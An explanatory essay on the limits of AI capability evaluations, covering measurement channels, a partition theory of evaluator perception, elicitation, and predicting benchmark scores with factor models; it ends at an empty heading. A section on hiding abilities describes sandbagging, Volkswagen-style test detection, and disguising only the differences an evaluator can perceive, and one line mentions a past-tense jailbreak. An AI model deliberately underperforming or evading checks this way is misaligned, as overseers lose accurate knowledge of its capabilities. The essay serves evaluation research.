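# Can an Evaluation Battery Reveal Capabilities Its Designers Have No Measurement Channel For?

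## What is a measurement channel, and how can a set of tests lack one?

An evaluation battery is a fixed set of test items with fixed rules for scoring the replies. Psychologists have long used batteries to test schoolchildren, patients and army recruits, and have built others for apes, crows and infants. AI companies and government institutes now run them on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The evaluator gives and grades the tests, and the subject, which may be a person, animal or machine, takes them. The evaluator can be an examiner with a stopwatch, a program that runs code the subject wrote, or a second AI model that marks the first one's answers.

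Any battery reflects what its designers thought to look for and had the means to look for. It might still reveal an ability that they cannot perceive, prompt, record or score, because a battery can lack the means to measure something in several ways, and these may not all have the same consequences.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a system can do under some reachable condition, whether or not it does so during a test. For example, a person who can read only with glasses still has the capability to read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The limits of "reachable" are unclear, because almost any network could acquire almost any skill with enough retraining, and at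 some point the evaluator is teaching the skill rather than testing for it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It can find the best allocation, but the bias spoils the result when those factors are present. Ordinary tests can entirely miss a change in propensity. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet their scores on benchmarks, the field's standardised tests, stayed close to those of more reliable models.

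A behavioural test records only behaviour, and the same behaviour can have many explanations, so inferring a capability from a score always takes an argument. In 1892 George Romanes described a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the thumb-piece with the other and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. Kozzy Voudouris, in a post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, writes that the cat may have understood latches, copied the people she lived with, or found the movements by trial and error. The explanation matters because a cat that understood latches could probably open a slightly different door, whereas one that had learned by trial and error probably could not.

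Evaluators use prompts, tools or further training to try to bring what a subject does closer to what it can do. This is called elicitation.

### The four links

A measurement channel is the path from an ability to a score. It needs an input that calls on the ability, an output that expresses it, a record of that output, and a scoring rule that registers the ability. In a test of perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, the input is a note from a piano, the output is the spoken name, the record is the examiner's sheet, and the rule is a key that pairs each note with its name. If any one of these is missing, a singer with perfect pitch gets the same mark as everyone else.

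The input is most clearly missing when the battery and the subject share no medium. An agent that has learned by trial and reward to move around a simulated world may be able to keep track of an object that has rolled behind a wall. But it can't take in a written exam, so the exam never prompts it to use that ability. Voudouris's research group avoided this problem by building the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual laboratory for testing artificial agents. Its tests need no language because they draw on experiments with animals and with children too young to talk.

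A test must also leave the subject room to express the ability. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a language model may use on a task. Under a tight cap, a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a proof gets the same zero as a model with no idea how to begin. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. On the main five, they allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand or more times the usual budgets, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems,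 and Humanity's Last Exam, where the published limit was 64,000 tokens. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a fixed cap can understate ability by more with each generation. Some of the gain came from feedback rather than extra tokens. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model learned how each submission had scored, which mattered a good deal on Humanity's Last Exam.

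A record can omit something its subject did. For example, a tape that stops at the upper limit of human hearing captures none of a bat's echolocation calls. AI research papers often omit the conditions that produced a result. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which evaluators can switch on or off, that makes them work through intermediate steps before answering. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose which setting the evaluators used. Suppose a model solves a problem with reasoning on and fails with it off, and a paper reports only the failure, without the setting. Readers cannot tell from that paper that the model is able to solve the problem. The audit does not show how often this happens, because Gringras and Salahshoor left re-running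 the evaluations to future work.

The last link is the scoring rule, which can be too coarse to register partial progress. The Last Ones, one of the cybersecurity tests in McFadyen and colleagues' study, is a long simulated operation with 32 milestones, and they scored each model by the share it completed. A rule that gave credit only for reaching the end would give a model that completed 31 milestones the same zero as one that failed at the first. Under such a rule, steady improvement in the underlying skill would appear as a long run of scores near zero followed by a sharp rise. If a model completes each milestone with probability *p*, and the milestones are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³², which is under 0.1% when *p* is 0.8, about 3% at 0.9, about 19% at 0.95 and about 72% at 0.99. Real milestones are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern.

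*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a curve of that shape across 19 models. Scores stayed near zero until training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations, then rose sharply. The final step in one part of the benchmark is simple division, which should not require the largest training runs, and the paper suggests that errors accumulating over the earlier steps may explain the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly advises researchers to replace exact-match scoring with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability has suddenly emerged.

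But some jumps remain under a finer scoring rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models still fell into separate clusters when the pass mark was replaced with a continuous error score, the largest error on any single token of the answer. A coarse rule can hide partial progress, but a score of zero under a coarse rule is not evidence that the model made any.

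A test can produce a number without having a measurement channel. In *Position*, a paper against giving human psychological tests to AI systems, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may return a value, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a personality or intelligence test on a particular human population. Outside that population, the test can still be scored, but the score may mean something else or nothing. An evaluator who checks only that every item produced a result will not notice this problem.

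### Three readings of the question

An ability for which the designers "have no measurement channel" may be untargeted, unreached or unperceived.

An untargeted ability is one that nobody wrote a test for but that affects the scores anyway. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car on trial drives, where some roads have more bends and some days have more fog. If the car does worse as the fog thickens, the results contain information about how well it copes with fog, even if the testers didn't set out to test that. Sühr and colleagues give the standard formula for the score on an item, *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *ξ* is the hidden trait, *α* a constant, *ε* noise, and *λ* the "loading", or the strength of the trait's influence on that item. For an untargeted ability, *λ* is nonzero on at least some items and all four links exist, although no designer intended this.

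No such accident happens with an unreached ability, because either no item supplies an input that calls on it or no permitted reply can express it. A subject that has the ability therefore answers the whole battery exactly as it would without it. The agent facing the written exam and the singer in an exam without a piano are both in this position.

An unperceived ability is used during the test and changes the subject's replies, but the evaluator cannot perceive the change. Imagine a colour-blind examiner who asks a child to sort red cards from green ones. The child sorts them perfectly, but the examiner sees two piles of the same colour. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a formal theory on this situation, starting from the premise that an evaluator must give the same verdict to any two things it cannot tell apart. An agent's discrimination is the set of differences it can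 detect. Discrimination is necessary for a capability but not sufficient. The child must see red and green as different in order to sort the cards, but could see the difference without being able to sort them.

Whether an ability counts as unperceived depends on what we count as part of the evaluator. An examiner with a colour meter can detect the difference between the piles. Much AI testing relies on such instruments. For the coding benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, a harness runs the model's program against tests, and no human or AI judge has to see what makes the code correct. Mahran allows for such cases but notes that the theory's central test needs an extra assumption when scoring works by running the reply or checking its side effects.

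The answer to the question may differ for untargeted, unreached and unperceived abilities, and an argument that settles it for one does not automatically apply to the others.

### Why the question matters for AI

Developers of general-purpose AI train a model on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and find out afterwards what it can do. They don't start from a list of required functions and write a test for each, as the engineers of a pocket calculator can. Bengio and colleagues note in their glossary that training can produce capabilities nobody expected, and that even someone who knew every detail of how a model was trained would struggle to forecast them. Whoever writes the battery therefore has to guess which capabilities to test.

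Those guesses matter because companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they decide whether a model should be released, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have since expanded their own testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models.

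*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the aim of such testing as finding out what AI systems can and cannot do. Release decisions often depend on what a system cannot do, which is harder to establish. Passing a well-made test shows that a subject can do at least that much, a one-sidedness that Mahran proves for a formal model of testing. A failure is evidence against the ability only if all four links of the channel were in place.

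Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evaluation gap. They write that current methods assess both capabilities and propensities unreliably, and that testing before release often fails to predict how a model behaves in the real world. Some of the errors they list overstate what a model can do. For instance, models can use shortcuts to reach correct answers on multiple-choice benchmarks. Other errors are omissions, because testers cannot foresee every use of a model or every way it can fail. Researchers have got past safety training, for example, by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A missing measurement channel also causes omissions, and it is hard to deal with because the results can still look normal.

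### Hiding an ability is a different problem

A subject can also score low on purpose. AI researchers call this sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues note that it has appeared in experiments. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), recall how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance until they ended. The test's input, output, record and scoring rule all worked. AI developers could build systems that do the same, and Gasser and colleagues add that a model can learn to optimise for test conditions without anyone directing it to.

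An unintended gap needs no such adaptation. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a subject that tries its best on every item. If its ability would then show in the scores, the earlier low score came from the subject's conduct; otherwise, the fault lies in the battery. Mahran distinguishes both from under-elicitation, in which the subject hides nothing and the evaluator could register the ability, but the prompts, tools or training were not good enough to bring it out. More elicitation may fix that, but it does not help when the battery has no way to register the ability.

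The problems overlap in one respect. A subject that is hiding an ability only needs to disguise the differences that the evaluator can perceive.

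## What can a fixed set of tests prove about distinctions the evaluator cannot perceive?

Mahran's partition theory describes what an evaluator like the colour-blind examiner can still prove. It grew out of an older puzzle about whether two people can ever establish that they perceive the world alike. In *Perception Lie Paradox*, Mahran (2012) imagined two people looking at tomatoes. One sees red and the other sees what the first would call blue. Each assumes the other's colour words describe the same experience as their own, so they can talk about tomatoes for years without a misunderstanding. This requires a one-to-one match between their experiences, but the matched experiences can differ.

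### Perception as a partition

Suppose an evaluator who sees shapes but not colours is shown four cards: a red circle, a green circle, a red square and a green square. The evaluator cannot tell the two circles apart, or the two squares. Mahran describes any agent's perception by grouping the inputs it cannot tell apart into cells, which together form the agent's partition. The evaluator's partition has two cells, circles and squares. A fully sighted subject has four cells with one card in each. A subject that sees colour but not shape has a red cell and a green cell.

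One partition refines another if it keeps apart everything that the other keeps apart. The fully sighted subject's partition refines the evaluator's. The colour-blind subject's does too, because it is the same as the evaluator's and any partition refines itself. The colour-only subject's does not, since it merges the red circle with the red square. But the evaluator's partition doesn't refine the colour-only subject's either, because the evaluator merges the two circles. Each sees a difference that the other misses. Mahran expects this to be typical of agents with different designs, so it can be misleading to ask whether an AI model sees more or less than a human evaluator, because it may see more in some respects and less in others.

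The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. Let *S*(*x*) be what the subject perceives when given input *x*, so that its reply is *r*(*S*(*x*)) for some fixed rule *r*. If the subject merges *x* and *y*, meaning *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*), it must give both the same reply. Liu (2026) proves a similar result for language models in *LLM Capability Limits*. If a system merges two equally common inputs with opposite right answers, its average accuracy on them cannot exceed one half, however long it reasons, unless something such as a new tool or new evidence lets it tell them apart.

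The axiom applies to the evaluator as well, since a verdict is a kind of reply.

### The echo test

In the echo test, the evaluator sends the subject an input, and the subject passes if it sends back something the evaluator cannot distinguish from the original. Mahran's 2012 paper has an early version, in which one person says "Hello", another repeats the sound, and the first hears the same word and concludes that they understand each other.

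Suppose the subject has its own copies of the four cards. The evaluator shows each card in turn, and the subject hands over one of its own. A fully sighted subject and a colour-blind subject can both pass 4 of 4 by handing over a circle for each circle and a square for each square.

The colour-only subject has to give the same reply to both red cards. If it hands back a circle, it passes on the red circle and fails on the red square, and if it hands back a square, the reverse happens. The green cards work the same way, so it passes exactly 2 of 4 whatever it does. A blind subject that always hands back the same card also passes exactly 2 of 4, so the score doesn't show that the colour-only subject can see something the evaluator can't.

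### The two theorems

Mahran calls the first theorem "emulation from above". It states that any subject whose partition refines the evaluator's can pass the whole echo test. To see why, write *E*(*x*) for what the evaluator perceives on meeting *x*. Each of the subject's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's cells, so the subject's own perception is enough to settle what the evaluator would perceive. In symbols, there is a function *h* with *h*(*S*(*x*)) = *E*(*x*). For each thing *e* that the evaluator might perceive, the subject can pick a standard reply *c*(*e*) that looks that way to the evaluator, so that *E*(*c*(*e*)) = *e*. This assumes that the subject has at least one possible reply in each of the evaluator's cells. Now let the subject answer every input with *c*(*h*(*S*(*x*))). The evaluator perceives

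*E*(*c*(*h*(*S*(*x*)))) = *h*(*S*(*x*)) = *E*(*x*),

which is what the evaluator perceived on looking at the input.

In the card example, a fully sighted subject ignores colour and answers every circle with, say, the red circle. A colour-blind subject can follow the same rule. Their replies would then be identical, so no marking scheme could tell the two subjects apart.

The second theorem, "detection from below", applies when a subject merges two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common. The subject gives both inputs the same reply, so it fails on at least one of them if the evaluator tests both. On the echo test, this applies to every pair that the subject merges and the evaluator separates, because no reply can look to the evaluator like both inputs.

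It follows that a subject can pass the echo test on every input exactly when its partition refines the evaluator's. Mahran also proves that no other test the same evaluator can grade certifies more about the subject's discrimination. An evaluator can grade a test if the acceptable replies are the same for any two inputs that look alike to the evaluator. Better questions cannot raise this limit, though they may reveal a great deal about what the subject can do with the distinctions it draws.

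A perfect score proves that the subject can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, but it sets no upper limit on what else the subject can distinguish. A failure proves that the subject cannot distinguish some pair that the evaluator can, but only if the subject knows how the evaluator perceives the inputs and is trying to pass. Otherwise, the subject may have misunderstood what the evaluator perceives or failed deliberately. Tests can therefore prove that a distinction is absent only if the evaluator draws that distinction.

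The mathematics is standard, as Mahran acknowledges. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved a related result: one experiment is at least as informative as another for every possible decision if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. A subject can discard information but cannot recover a distinction it never perceived.

An evaluator can't tell from a perfect score whether a test was too coarse. Many AI benchmarks are limited to what people can see. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) accepted a visual question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. That requirement makes sense for their purpose, which was to find everyday skills that AI models lack, and they found some. GPT-6-Astra, the best of the eight models they tested, solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions in at least one of three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting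 questions. (They had removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures understate how well the models see in general.) But the benchmark could not distinguish a model with perfect human eyesight from one that also saw differences no person can see, because both would score 100%.

### Seeing a difference without using it

The second theorem shows why discrimination is necessary for competence. If a task contains two inputs with no correct answer in common, a subject that treats them as the same must get at least one wrong. Discrimination isn't sufficient, though, because a subject may perceive the difference and not use it.

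This happens often in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, they used an internal probe, a tool that reads information from a model's internal activity, to check whether the model had registered the right answer. They estimate that it had in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for the internal probe's own mistakes. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant part of the image corrected errors twice as often when the internal probe had found the evidence as when it had not.

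Those two models are small and fairly old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems, but other models show the same pattern. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied three models on twelve benchmarks and could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the models' intermediate layers, though that evidence had little effect on the output.

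So neither passing nor failing the echo test directly shows what a subject can do. A pass shows only that the subject draws every distinction the evaluator draws. A task may require finer distinctions, and a subject that draws all the distinctions a task requires may still fail it. Nor does a wrong answer on an ordinary benchmark show that a model missed the relevant difference, since a model that miscounts eggs may have registered every egg.

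### Instruments, answer keys and second observers

If the colour-blind evaluator is given a red filter, green shapes look darker than red ones through it, so the evaluator can tell all four cards apart by looking at each with and without the filter. The subjects haven't changed, but a reply now has to match the original in both colour and shape. The fully sighted subject can still pass 4 of 4. The colour-blind subject has to give the same reply to both circles and the same reply to both squares, so it can match at most one of each.

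| What the subject sees | Best score, colour-blind evaluator | Best score, evaluator with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shape only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Colour only | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Neither | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Now only the fully sighted subject can get a perfect score, and the colour-only subject does better than the blind one. In the theory, the person and the filter together count as a new evaluator with a finer partition. Mahran lets researchers decide in each study what to include as part of an agent. They can count a language model as the network alone or as the network with its prompts and tools, and they have the same choice for the evaluator.

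An outside answer key works similarly. Suppose a colleague who can see colour numbers the backs of all the cards, including the subject's copies, and writes down which numbers match. The colour-blind evaluator can then mark colour matching perfectly by checking the numbers. But the key can contain only distinctions that its writer drew or measured, and the evaluator must be able to find the right entry, which is impossible if two unnumbered cards look the same to them.

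An extra observer adds something exactly when it separates two inputs that all the existing observers merge. Mahran calls this condition the join criterion. It follows from the fact that the join of several partitions separates two inputs whenever at least one of the partitions does. Ten more colour-blind evaluators would add nothing here. The colour-only subject did no better than a blind one on the original test, but together with the colour-blind evaluator it would tell all four cards apart.

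Mahran gives a similar example with worked solutions to arithmetic problems. One judge reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9, so it cannot tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same digit. Another judge reads only the reasoning. Together they can distinguish all twenty combinations of final digit and sound or flawed reasoning, which neither could do alone. Averaging the votes of similar judges can still reduce random error, a benefit of panels that the criterion leaves out.

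*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) shows how a second observer can find distinctions that the first misses. Many vision-language models at the time relied on CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represented as nearly identical but that DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, represented as clearly different. They looked at such pairs, worked out what CLIP had missed, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The final test had 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of the pairs, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that.

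The theory suggests that a model might do worse than guessing because it merges the two images. It then gives the same answer to both, which is wrong for one of them, so it gets no credit for the pair. CLIP fits this explanation only approximately, since its representations were very similar but not identical, and other errors could also produce low scores. Retraining can change which images a model separates. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuned CLIP models scored higher than the originals on a related set of 135 pairs.

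The search found pairs of images on which the two networks disagreed, so no one had to suspect beforehand that CLIP was weak on orientation. But a person then had to see the difference between the images to write a question about it. If DINOv2 had separated two images that look identical to people, that pair could not have become a question in this test.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the subject carries nothing over from one item to the next. Suppose the evaluator always shows the two circles first and then the two squares. A subject that sees nothing but can count will pass all four items by handing back two circles and then two squares. Any fixed battery given in a fixed order has this weakness. *Eyes Wide Shut?* avoided it by asking the models each question separately, but this is harder with an agent working through a long task.

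A subject that merges inputs can also pass by chance. If the colour-only subject hands back a circle for a red card with probability *p*, and a square otherwise, it passes on both red cards with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* is one half. Mahran proves that the same maximum holds for any merged pair. But if the evaluator shows each red card five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand.

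The proof that a perfect score guarantees a lower bound also requires the evaluator to try every input, which no real battery does. Suppose the battery contains only the red circle and the green square. The colour-only subject can get a perfect score without seeing shape by answering "circle" for red and "square" for green. The score then shows only that the subject can tell those two cards apart. Something similar can happen with real benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues progressively blurred images, a substantial fraction of the models' answers stayed the same throughout and kept earning credit. Those items did not require the models to use the detail in the picture. Pairing each item with a similar image that has a different answer would make it harder to answer correctly without that detail.

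Random testing takes many draws when the relevant inputs are rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if these inputs make up a fraction *ε* of all inputs, an evaluator needs about ln(1/*η*)/*ε* random draws to include at least one with probability 1 − *η*. If one input in a thousand is relevant, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 draws. Catching a merged pair takes somewhat more, because both members must be drawn. Choosing each question based on earlier answers can help if the rare inputs follow a pattern that the evaluator can discover, but Srivastava proves that it hardly helps in the worst case, where they are scattered unpredictably.

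The first theorem proves that a suitable rule exists, but not that the subject can compute it. Liu's theory does include a limited computational budget, and in one of its examples the subject that sees more does worse. The task is equivalent to saying whether two coins show the same face. A subject that sees only the first coin always gives the same answer and is right half the time. Another subject sees both coins but is always wrong, because the only rule it can compute within its budget is the opposite of the right one, though a larger budget could let it answer correctly every time.

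Another problem is that any system that can repeat its input word for word passes the echo test. In the theory, it then counts as separating every input from every other, whether or not it understands any of them. Many language models can do this with short texts. For them, a pass shows only that they can tell one string of text from another, and the second theorem is of little use. Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase instead if the aim is to measure competence. The second theorem is probably more useful for images and sounds, which many models compress before any other processing.

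Lastly, a partition cannot correctly describe graded perception. If an agent cannot tell *x* from *y* and cannot tell *y* from *z*, a partition must put all three in one cell. But a person may be unable to tell the first of three shades of green from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third are different. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to this kind of perception.

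### The traces a finer subject may leave

The first theorem shows that a subject with finer perception than the evaluator can look like the evaluator's equal, but not that it will. The subject would have to know how the evaluator perceives things, or happen to reply as if it did, and many subjects have no reason to try.

Suppose the fully sighted subject hands back the same card it was shown each time. The colour-blind evaluator scores it 4 of 4 and doesn't notice that the colours match. A colour film of the test would show that the subject answered green with green and red with red, so anyone who later marked the film with a filter would find the ability. This works only if the evaluator keeps the replies themselves, because the original scores don't record colour.

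Other traces are visible immediately but may look like mistakes. Suppose the colour-only subject answers red cards with a circle and green cards with a square. The colour-blind evaluator shows it a red circle and a green circle, which look identical to the evaluator, and scores the first reply as a pass and the second as a failure. The evaluator could instead number the backs of the cards and repeat the test in random order. If card 1 always gets a circle and card 2 always gets a square, the subject must be perceiving some difference between them. According to Mahran, one agent can confirm that another sees more finely only if the other gives distinguishable replies to inputs that the first cannot tell apart. Even then, the evaluator learns that the subject separates the two cards but not whether it is right about how they differ.

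A well-known example from cryptography shows how to look for such a trace on purpose. A colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them. They show one to a sighted friend, put both behind their back, bring one out, and ask whether it is the same ball. They know the answer because they kept track of the balls by hand. If the friend couldn't see any difference, each answer would be a guess, and the chance of getting 20 right in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore give the colour-blind person overwhelming evidence that the balls differ, without their needing to know what colour is. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because keeping track of the balls gives the evaluator a second way to tell them apart. The method does require a cooperative friend, two balls that actually differ, and someone who thinks to ask the question.

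### The argument from insufficient elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already concluded, for a different reason, that tests give only lower bounds. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluators have no principled way of knowing whether they have brought out the best a model can do. A better prompt, more training or new tools might let a model pass a test it had failed. Their main example is a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. With it, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

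This argument is about the subject's performance, whereas Mahran's is about the evaluator's perception, and either problem can occur without the other. The buffer overflow test registered success once the model achieved it. In the card test, the fully sighted subject already scores 4 of 4 in front of the colour-blind evaluator, so better prompts cannot raise the score, which still doesn't show that the subject sees colour. If evaluators somehow knew that they had elicited everything, Barnett and Thiergart's objection would no longer apply to the tasks they had tested, but Mahran's still would.

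An evaluator who suspects poor elicitation should work harder to elicit the subject's capabilities, while one who suspects a gap in their own perception needs an instrument, a key or a different kind of observer. If the subject is cooperative and the evaluator tries every input, a failed echo test proves that the subject lacks a distinction. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a failure to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence of its absence is therefore more pessimistic than the card example requires. It is still a reasonable warning about current practice, because real evaluations rarely come close to meeting those conditions.

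Barnett and Thiergart also point out that evaluators have to know which capabilities to investigate, and that a model may learn from data no human has absorbed. For example, a language model also trained on genomes might spot biological threats that people miss. Further training is a common way to bring out a weak ability, but they note that it needs examples, and nobody can supply examples of a skill that no person has.

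## Can scores on existing tests predict abilities nobody has tested?

Mahran's theory describes what a test can prove about each distinction separately. In practice, abilities tend to be correlated. A pupil who is good at algebra is usually good at geometry too, so an examiner who has set only an algebra paper can make a decent guess about the pupil's geometry. Such a guess is weaker than the lower bound that a passed test gives, but it extends to abilities that no item tested. If the correlations are strong enough, designers could learn a good deal from a battery about abilities they never set out to measure.

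### The factor model

Psychologists describe this bundling with a factor model. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on many different mental tests correlate positively, and he explained this by a general factor behind them all. The version that Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies to AI benchmarks allows for several factors. With two of them, a subject's level of some ability *y* is

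*y* = *λ*₁*f*₁ + *λ*₂*f*₂ + *s*.

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are latent factors, which researchers don't observe directly but infer from how scores on many tests rise and fall together. The ability's loadings on these factors are *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. The last term, *s*, is the part specific to this ability. By definition, it is uncorrelated with the factors and with the specific part of any other ability. A test score also contains random error, which is hard to separate from *s* in practice.

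Suppose geometry has a loading of 0.8 on general reasoning and 0.4 on spatial skill, the two factors are independent, and all the variables have a variance of 1. The factors then account for 0.8² + 0.4², or 80%, of the variance in geometry, and the other 20% is specific to geometry. An examiner who knows these loadings and has worked out a pupil's scores on both factors from other exams can predict the 80%.

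AI benchmarks look promising for this approach. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard on which 96 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

### BenchPress

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. They collected published results from company announcements, technical documents and leaderboards, and put them in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After they dropped models and benchmarks with too few results, the matrix had 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of its cells.

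Two factors were enough to describe most of the score matrix. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the smallest errors. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in each of four blocks of the matrix that had no gaps. This second result is less impressive because the blocks were small. The one with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent directions, so two factors would have to explain at least 40% of the variation there whatever the scores were.

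The first factor is close to general ability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The newest large models score highest on it, and small or old models score lowest. The second factor separates benchmarks by subject, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

Their prediction method, BenchPress, is a form of matrix completion, a technique for filling the gaps in a table from the patterns in its known entries. It works as follows:

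1. Convert each percentage score *p* to log(*p*/(100 − *p*)). This stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 67%.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A model's average across its benchmarks then serves as a first guess for any score it lacks.
3. Give each model two numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each benchmark two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. Correct the first guess by adding *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.
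4. Choose these numbers to fit the known scores, with a penalty for large values. The program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats.
5. Use the finished numbers to fill every gap, and undo the first two steps to get back to ordinary scores.

For example, take a model whose average is 0.5, with *u* = (1, −0.5), and a benchmark with *v* = (0.2, 0.6). The correction is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so BenchPress predicts that the model will score 0.4 standard deviations above average on that benchmark.

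The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, whereas guessing each benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict all the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles). Given a model's scores on these, BenchPress predicted the rest of its known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is somewhat too low because it counts the five benchmarks' own scores as predictions with zero error, and because the search picked the five using the same matrix it used to measure the error.

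A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and GPT-5.1, in November of that year. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own, chosen at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Here too the revealed scores count as zero error, which lowers the median more as more scores are revealed. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so revealing ten set nearly half of its errors to zero, and its median error was 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 known scores, and its median error with ten revealed was still 5.7.

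Even so, the method works for its purpose, which is to help developers decide which evaluations they can skip. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Its accuracy also held up on a larger August 2026 matrix of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with a median error of 4.43 points on hidden scores.

### Where the predictions fail

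The median error doesn't show how large the biggest errors are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time. These ranges were about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 60 might have a true score anywhere from about 46 to 74.

Errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, where few models had scores, or where no other benchmark tracked the results closely. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check, 127 correlated at 0.85 or higher with at least one other benchmark. But some of these correlations are based on very little data. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99 across only five models, all of them among the best available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that with so few models, nearly any two benchmarks will correlate.

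BenchPress predicted scores less accurately for weaker models, models without a reasoning mode, and models unlike any other in the matrix. Its predictions for new models also got worse when it could learn only from much older ones. This is a serious weakness for an evaluator worried about surprises, because a model with a surprising ability departs from the pattern of its predecessors. The study also did not cover audio and speech, robotics, or scientific simulators, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos leave open whether two factors would be enough in those areas.

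### Abilities with no column

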